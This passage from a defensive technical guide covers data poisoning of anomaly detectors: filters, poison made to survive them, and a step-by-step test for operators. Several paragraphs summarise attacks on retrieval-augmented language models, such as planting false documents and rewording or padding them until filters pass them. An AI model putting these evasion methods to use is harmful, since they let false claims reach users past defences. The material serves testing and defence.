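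Robust estimates can protect the model as well as the threshold. On Abilene, ANTIDOTE's robust components roughly halved the miss rate. But a robust method is not always the best choice. The MCD detector calculates its centre and spread from the most compact part of the training data, which should protect it from outliers. On the SWaT data, its F1 fell by 0.126, nearly three times as much as ordinary PCA's, and on clean data it had the lowest F1 of all eleven detectors and the highest implied false alarm rate. Ozbek and colleagues ran it with default settings, so tuning might have helped.

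### Cleaning the training data

Sanitisation removes suspicious records before training. The most common method is to score the training data with an anomaly detector and discard the records with the highest scores. The operator rarely knows how many records are bad, so it is difficult to choose how many to discard.

Suppose the operator of the idealised detector always discards the top 5% of training scores, then sets the threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations of the rest.

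| True share of anomalies | Misses without the filter | Threshold with the filter | Misses with the filter | False alarm rate with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 2.59 | 0.8% | 0.48% |
| 5% | 38% | 2.99 | 2.2% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 82% | 4.30 | 24% | 0.001% |

If the operator guesses the number of anomalies correctly, the filter repairs almost all of the damage. If the data are clean, it discards only normal records, and false alarms more than triple. Deleting the highest calibration scores has the same effect. If there are twice as many anomalies as the operator assumed, the filter leaves half of them in and the detector misses 24% of attacks.

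Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022), in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, do not fix the share in advance. Their detector is a one-class SVM that monitors the requests a program makes to the operating system. Before training, the clustering method DBSCAN finds dense groups of records, and the operator discards any record outside them. If DBSCAN finds more than one group, an expert has to inspect the data.

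The tests added attack records equal to 5% to 20% of the normal ones. The most harmful strategy used the attacks furthest from the detector's boundary, and less than 10% of these could reduce accuracy to 0.5. Filtering returned accuracy almost to its original level. For one attack, accuracy was 0.84 after filtering, compared with 0.85 before the poisoning. In some tests it ended slightly higher than before the poisoning, perhaps because the filter also removed noisy normal records.

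You cannot tell from accuracy alone which error the poison caused. The test data contained equal numbers of normal and attack records, so accuracy is one minus the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate. A detector that always raises an alarm and one that never does both score 0.5. An accuracy of 0.84 means the two error rates add up to 32%, which could be 16% each or 2% and 30%.

The poison in this test was also easy to recognise. A record needed about 100 close neighbours to count as the core of a group, and the datasets contained only 91 to 173 attack records of each kind. An attacker with more records could form a dense group. The expert would see a group that stood apart from the normal data, but DBSCAN would merge one that touched the normal group.

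A newer filter also works without knowing the share of bad records. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, rely on how a neural network behaves early in training:

1. Train an autoencoder on the contaminated data for only ten rounds.
2. After each round, measure how closely each record resembles its reconstruction.
3. Calculate how much that resemblance fluctuates from one round to the next.
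4. Discard the records whose fluctuation is unusual, using isolation forest to pick them out.

Any detector can then train on the remaining records. Masakuna and colleagues tested eight detectors on ten datasets, and cleaning improved F1 by 11.2% on average. LOF gained the most, which is consistent with its losses on the SWaT data. On one set of network attacks, its average F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.80. The plain autoencoder often gained nothing, and a few combinations got slightly worse. Precision and detection rate both improved in most cases, so the gains did not come simply from trading one error for the other.

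The filter kept at least 90% of the normal records, but it also discarded some from training sets that contained no anomalies. Most of the normal records it removed lay in sparse regions or at their edges, where rare but harmless activity lies, such as the monthly file transfer on the example network link. If the filter removes every example of that transfer, the detector will raise an alarm each time the transfer runs. Masakuna and colleagues suggest that people may need to check the discarded records. Their filter also performs poorly once anomalies make up more than about 23% of the data, because they are then no longer rare enough to stand out.

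### Poison designed to survive the filter

The contamination in both tests was attack records that nobody had designed to get past the filter. Experiments on classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of two classes, suggest how much such design matters.

In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) tested a filter against "optimal" poison, which consists of records an attacker calculates to do the most damage to a classifier. These records looked so unlike genuine data that the filter removed them and greatly reduced the damage. Genuine records given the wrong label did less harm to an unprotected classifier. But the filter could not reliably find them, so they did more harm than the optimal poison when the filter was in place.

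In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed poison that gets past filters and does great damage. They tested it against five filters that each discard the most suspicious records, for example the top 5%. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

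An attacker can get poisoned records past a filter in two ways. Some filters judge a record by its closest neighbours, and these fail if the attacker puts enough poisoned records in the same place. If the filter measures the distance to the fifth-closest record, six identical records are enough, since each has five others at a distance of zero. Other filters measure the distance to the centre of the data, which a few records can hardly move. The attacker then calculates the most harmful records that still lie within the permitted distance.

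Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test data and full knowledge of the training procedure, so their figures are close to a worst case. They also reported only the overall error, not false alarms and misses separately. But the reasoning also applies to anomaly detectors. The nearest-neighbour filter fails for the same reason the nearest-neighbour detector failed on the SWaT data.

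A filter can still limit the damage. Suppose the idealised detector discards every training record that scores above 3, and the attacker places 5% of the records just below that score. The new threshold is 3.65, and the detector misses 9% of attacks, compared with 38% if the same share of ordinary anomalies had entered without a filter. Although the poisoning increases misses, it lowers the false alarm rate to 0.013%.

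The limit holds only if the filter's cutoff stays at 3. If the operator screens the next batch of data with the new threshold, the attacker can place poison just below 3.65 and raise the threshold again. The weekly cleaning on the simulated Abilene traffic failed this way because each poisoned model filtered the data for the next one.

*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* proposes a defence that doesn't require finding the contaminated records. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its outputs using evidence collected after deployment. Unlike a new threshold, this adjustment can change the order of the scores, so it could in principle restore lost separation and reduce both errors. This works only if the evidence separates attacks from normal events better than the damaged model does, and if the poisoner can't also influence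 that evidence.

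## How should an operator test a detector that may be poisoned?

No defence in the last section protected every detector, so an operator has to measure how poisoned data would affect the one in use. The test described here checks whether the current model is already damaged and finds how much poisoned data can enter training before the rate of false alarms or missed detections passes an acceptable limit.

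The operator should set those limits before seeing any results, based on how much harm a missed attack and a false alarm would each do. In the examples below, the detector may miss at most 5% of each kind of attack and raise false alarms on at most 0.3% of normal events.

### Step 1: List who can alter which data

The list decides which kinds of poison the operator needs to simulate. For a waterworks, it might look like this:

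| Who | What they can alter | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who sends network traffic | Events the detector later learns from | 2% of each week's records, indefinitely |
| Intruder who controls one sensor | One signal | Every reading of that signal |
| Employee who labels events | Labels on validation data | Any label |
| Intruder in the database | Stored records and calibration scores | Any record, until the next integrity check |

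The list should include outsiders even if the database is secure. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, but outsiders had some in the real cases in its taxonomy because the services kept learning from what the public sent them. For example, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

Good records make it easier to put numbers in the last column. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends digital signatures and a log of data changes that nobody can rewrite. These measures make it hard to alter stored data unnoticed, but a valid signature proves only that a record hasn't changed since someone signed it. The chaff on the Abilene network was real traffic, correctly recorded, so it would have passed this check.

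### Step 2: Keep reference events away from the training process

The reference set contains normal events and known attacks. The training process must not have access to it, and neither should the people and programs listed in step 1. If poison reaches the reference events too, a damaged detector can pass the test.

The operator should split the normal events into two parts, one for resetting the threshold in step 5 and the other for measuring false alarms. If the operator used the same events for both, the measured false alarm rate would automatically match its target.

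Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a guide from a team that builds intrusion detectors, suggests locking systems down temporarily to record clean data. This keeps intruders out, but a locked-down network probably has less activity than a working one, so the detector may raise fewer false alarms on it. The test set should therefore also include verified events from ordinary operation.

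The simulated attacks should cover several types, because poison can hide one type and leave the others visible. Abstractions Lab also recommends adding simulated attacks to the training data once the detector has caught them. The operator can't use those attacks to test the detector afterwards, and needs to keep others out of the training data for testing.

Test attacks can also be too easy to recognise. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found this problem in tests of a different kind of detector, filters that try to block false documents. Attackers plant these documents in collections that some language models search to answer questions. In one widely used attack, each planted document begins with the exact question it is meant to answer. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted that question and changed nothing else, one filter's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. In another published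 test, word count alone separated planted documents from genuine ones with an AUC of 0.999.

An intrusion test would have the same flaw if every simulated attack came from one computer. To check, the operator can try to separate the test attacks from normal events using a single trivial property, such as the source address, the length or the time of day. If that works, the detector may be relying on that property, and real attacks may not share it.

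### Step 3: Compare the current detector with an older one

The operator now runs the current detector and the last trusted version on the reference events, each with its own threshold. The record should show the result for every event as well as the totals. Suppose the old version missed 25 of 1,000 attacks and the new one misses 30. The new version may miss the same 25 plus five more, or 30 attacks that the old one caught. The second result would be much more worrying, although the totals are the same.

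### Step 4: Poison copies of the training data

To find out how much poison the detector can withstand, the operator copies the training data to a separate system, adds poison to the copy and trains a new detector on it. CISA likewise advises testing AI on dedicated equipment before moving it to a working plant. The copies need the same protection as the originals because they contain the same sensitive data.

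The amounts should start at zero and increase past the largest share in step 1 until the detector exceeds a limit. Testing only one amount can be misleading. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested detectors for retrieval systems that gave a language model five documents at a time. When one of the five documents was poisoned, one detector stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim, but it stopped none when all five were poisoned.

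Each run should use the same programs as the real system, including any that screen the data or calculate the threshold. A simplified copy can introduce errors of its own. Kumar and Sahaym at first calibrated their version of a published filter on too few documents, and it blocked 94.5% of genuine medical documents. After they corrected this, it blocked 3.5%.

The test also has to cover several rounds of retraining. A test that stopped after one week would have missed most of the damage from the gradual attacks on the simulated Abilene traffic.

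Some of the test poison should imitate accidents, such as attacks that someone mislabeled as normal. Some should aim to hide a particular attack, and some to cause false alarms. Because training involves chance, the operator should train the detector several times with each amount of poison, including none. Otherwise the operator might mistake ordinary variation for the effect of the poison.

To evaluate a defence, such as a filter, the operator needs results on both clean and poisoned data, each with and without the defence. Dahal and Xiong tested a filter called TrustRAG this way. With one poisoned document per question, the attacker's claim appeared in 60 of 100 answers, both with and without the filter. The filter removed the claim from 20 answers, but it appeared in 20 others. With clean documents, the filter increased the number of answers containing the claim by 12.

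The filter gave no protection against the poison, but it made the clean results worse, so the gap between clean and poisoned results shrank by 12 percentage points. An operator who records only this gap could wrongly conclude that a filter works, so the report should give the error rates for clean and poisoned training data, each with and without the filter.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

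Whoever designs the test poison should know how the detector and its filters work, since a real attacker may find out. Kumar and Sahaym's filter missed only 3% of planted documents that hadn't been adapted to evade it. They then simulated an attacker who could repeatedly reword a document and check whether the filter accepted it. This attacker got 97.7% of the documents through.

NIST reports similar failures among defences against evasion. One group of researchers defeated 13 defences with attacks designed specifically for them, and recommends testing every new defence this way. The same advice applies to poisoning, since Koh and colleagues designed poison that got past data filters.

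Testing a detector with poison adapted to its defence can't prove that the detector is safe, because a real attacker may think of something the tester didn't. If the poison fails, the operator learns only that this tester couldn't beat the defence with the time and data available.

### Step 5: Reset the threshold on clean data

The operator then sets a new threshold for each poisoned model, using the clean normal events from step 2, and measures both errors again. Any remaining damage came from the model. An ROC curve for each model shows whether another threshold would do better.

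The table shows possible results for an idealised detector that scores events by their distance from the training average. Its original threshold is three standard deviations of the training data. Normal events follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and all the poison lies at 10. Type A attacks are centred on 5 and type B attacks on −5, both with the same spread as normal events. The new threshold restores the original false alarm rate of 0.27%.

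| Poison in the training data | False alarms before reset | Missed A before reset | Missed B before reset | Missed A after reset | Missed B after reset | AUC for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.003% | 25% | 19% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 0.9995 |
| 2% | practically 0 | 63% | 48% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 0.9992 |
| 5% | practically 0 | 99.6% | 95% | 11% | 1.4% | 0.997 |
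| 10% | practically 0 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 41% | 1.3% | 0.983 |

Before the threshold is reset, even 1% poison causes far too many misses. Resetting it brings the detector back within the 5% limit when poison makes up 1% or 2% of the data. With 5% poison, the detector still misses 11% of type A attacks after the reset, because the poison has moved the average towards them. A test with only type B attacks would not reveal this damage, as with the displaced centre earlier.

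### What accuracy, F1 and AUC leave out

Accuracy is the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly. When attacks are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on false alarms. The next table uses the earlier example of a million events a day, 100 of them attacks. All three detectors give each event the same score and differ only in their thresholds.

| | Clean, threshold 3 | Displaced, threshold 4.69 | Threshold too high for any alarm |
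|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 2.3% | 38% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 99.86% | 99.996% | 99.99% |
| F1 with 100 attacks per million events | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0 |
| F1 with equal numbers of attacks and normal events | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |

The poison increases the miss rate from 2.3% to 38%, yet accuracy improves. Even a detector that never raises an alarm has higher accuracy than the clean detector. F1 increases almost sixfold when the test has a realistic number of attacks, because the poisoned detector raises so few false alarms, but it falls when the test has equal numbers of attacks and normal events.

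The AUC doesn't change, since it doesn't depend on the threshold. Kumar and Sahaym found a less extreme case when they padded planted medical documents with shuffled words until they were as long as genuine ones. One of their filters had learned to treat short documents as suspicious, so the padding made the planted ones look safe. The filter's AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but at the threshold in use, its miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6%. With a threshold that blocked 5% of genuine documents, it would have missed 32%.

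This was evasion, not poisoning, because the filter's training data stayed clean. The experiment shows that a detector can rank events well and still fail at its threshold, but the size of the effect is weak evidence about poisoned anomaly detectors. Operators who want to compare their results with published ones may also find the necessary figures missing. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 evaluations of retrieval defences, and 12 of them gave no false positive rate at the threshold in use.

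An average over different attacks can also be misleading. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of image classifiers to make them put a particular picture of an aeroplane in the wrong category. They tried nine wrong categories for each of 100 pictures, and repeated every attempt eight times. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but 59% of the combinations of picture and category succeeded every time, and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

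Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge an attack by the targets that are hardest to attack, while defenders should find and protect the most vulnerable targets. An operator should therefore report a miss rate for each type of attack and base decisions on the highest rate. If a detector misses every attack of one type and none of nine others, the average miss rate over the ten types is only 10%.

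Xu and colleagues could often predict which pictures were vulnerable without running an attack, because pictures that clean models classified inconsistently during training were easier to poison. The closest equivalent in an anomaly detector is probably an attack that scores just above the threshold. Kloft and Laskov's results fit this, since the exploit closest to the accepted range needed the smallest share of poisoned data. An operator with limited time should test such attacks first.

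### How many test events are enough?

Suppose a detector catches all 100 test attacks. If its true miss rate were 3%, the chance of this result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore can't rule out a miss rate of about 3%. More generally, if a detector misses none of n attacks, the upper limit on its miss rate at 95% confidence is close to 3/n.

Measuring a rare false alarm rate takes many more events. For a true rate p and a permitted relative error r, the number of normal events needed for 95% confidence is about:

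n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r² × p)

With a rate of 0.1% and a permitted error of a tenth of that rate, n is about 384,000.

| What the operator wants to show | Test events needed |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 3% | 99 attacks, none missed |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 attacks, none missed |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 attacks, none missed |
| False alarm rate of 0.1%, to within half of that rate | About 15,000 normal events |
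| False alarm rate of 0.1%, to within a tenth of that rate | About 384,000 normal events |

A busy network may produce 384,000 events in minutes. The Abilene detector scored one time slot every five minutes, so it would have needed more than three and a half years to score that many slots. With three months of clean data, its operator could measure a false alarm rate of 0.1% only to within about 40% of its value.

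These numbers assume that the events are independent. A ten-minute attack produces 600 readings if a sensor reports every second, but it counts as one event. Repeating a test with the same events doesn't add independent evidence either. Kumar and Sahaym ran their tests five times with different random settings, but the documents hardly changed between runs, so they based their margins of error on the 40 separate questions rather than the number of runs.

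Showing that a detector has become worse takes fewer events than measuring its error rates precisely. Suppose two versions of a detector disagree on ten independent attacks, and the newer version misses all ten. If neither version were better, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. The comparison in step 3 can therefore reveal damage even when the reference set is too small to give precise error rates.

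### What if the labels are wrong?

Errors in the reference set can make poisoning look like an improvement. Suppose 0.1% of the events that the operator considers normal are undiscovered attacks. A clean detector that flags 0.1% of the truly normal events also flags these attacks, so its measured false alarm rate is 0.2%. If poisoning makes the detector miss these attacks but changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The operator would record half as many false alarms and might prefer the poisoned detector.

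Operators should examine the events on which the clean and poisoned detectors disagree. Dahal and Xiong did this for the 40 answers that changed when they switched on the TrustRAG filter. A simple text search had counted every answer that contained the attacker's claim as a successful attack. Of the 20 successes that the filter seemed to have introduced, only six were real. In the other 14, the language model mentioned the claim but questioned or rejected it.

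The scoring method also changed the ranking of the defences. In another test with 100 questions, the text search counted 46 successful attacks against TrustRAG and 42 against another defence, KeywordAgg. A language model that judged whether each answer supported the claim counted 7 against TrustRAG and 20 against KeywordAgg.

Some events will remain unclear even after careful review. The operator can calculate the miss rate twice, once counting the unclear events as attacks and once excluding them. If a detector misses 30 of 980 confirmed attacks and flags none of the 20 unclear events, its miss rate is between 3.1% and 5%. If the decision depends on which figure is right, the operator needs better labels before acting.

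### Deciding what to do

The decision depends on both error rates for the current detector and on the worst result for any type of attack:

| Result on the reference events | Action |
|---|---|
| Both errors are within the limits at the current threshold | Keep the detector |
| Both errors are within the limits only after a reset on clean data | Reset the threshold |
| No threshold works, but an earlier model passes | Restore that model and its threshold |
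| No saved model passes | Retrain from trusted data |

The upper end of the margin of error for the miss rate, not just the measured rate, should be within the 5% limit. If the detector misses one of 100 test attacks, the upper end is 4.7%, so the detector passes. If it misses two, the upper end is 6.2%, so the operator needs more test attacks before concluding that the detector passes.

Under the rule, an operator using the idealised detector from step 5 would set a new threshold if the poison level were 1% or 2%. At 5% or more, the operator would have to restore an earlier model or retrain.

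The next automatic update may replace a new threshold. If the training process calculates the replacement from the same poisoned data, the threshold will be wrong again. The operator has to calculate future thresholds from clean calibration data or remove the poisoned data before the update.

Before restoring an earlier model, the operator should test several saved versions, because slow poisoning may have affected the latest ones too. The chosen version must also pass tests on recent verified events, since normal activity may have changed after it was trained. The operator should keep data that arrived after that version was saved out of training until someone has checked it. NIST describes a method called poison forensics, which traces a wrong decision back to the training records that caused it.

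Abstractions Lab advises operators to retrain a detector that misses a simulated attack, but retraining on the same poisoned records would probably reproduce the fault. Operators therefore need trusted data, which might come from before the suspected poisoning or from a source the attacker couldn't reach. The new model has to go through the same test before it enters service. Until then, signatures or fixed safety limits can provide some protection.

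A detector that passes may still be poisoned, because an attacker could have trained it to miss a kind of attack that the reference set doesn't contain. Once the reference set exists, steps 3 and 5 are quick to run after every retraining. The poisoning runs in step 4 take longer, so an operator might repeat them only when the detector, its filters or its data sources change.

### How official guidance compares

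Current guidance covers many parts of this procedure, but none of the three main documents combines them into a test for poisoned detectors.

| Guidance | What it recommends | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy, section on poisoning | Monitoring standard performance measures, cleaning training data, protecting its origin, tracing harmful records | Amounts of poison to test, sample sizes, a separate test of the threshold |
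| NSA | Signed data, cleaning before every training run, separate evaluation data, new checks whenever data enter the model | Limits for the two errors, a method for testing with poison |
| CISA | Knowing both error rates, comparing false positives with the base rate, a known good state, backups, rules for switching to systems without AI | Amounts of poison to test, sample sizes, a way to tell threshold damage from model damage |

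NIST says availability poisoning is usually visible in measures such as accuracy, F1 and AUC because it makes them much worse. This fits attacks that ruin a whole model, but NIST also includes in this category poisoning that makes industrial detectors miss real attacks. Accuracy and F1 can both improve under that kind of poisoning, as the displaced threshold shows. NIST calls targeted poisoning, which affects only a few chosen events, "notoriously challenging to defend against".

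The reference events give better evidence than the speed of a change in performance, because they stay the same however quickly the detector changes. NSA advises operators to treat slow changes in performance as probable drift and sudden ones as a probable attack. This could be a useful first guess against a careless attacker, but the gradual attacks on Abilene and on the water-treatment detectors would have looked like drift.

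CISA comes closest to asking for the right measurements, since it wants operators to know how often the system raises false alarms and misses real problems. In its example of a system that predicts generator failures, CISA sets a target of 25% less downtime and limits data collection to 80% of the network's capacity, but requires only that false alarms be "rare".

NIST is preparing more specific guidance. In January 2026, it released a draft outline of security controls for organisations that use predictive AI, which includes most anomaly detectors (NIST, 2026).
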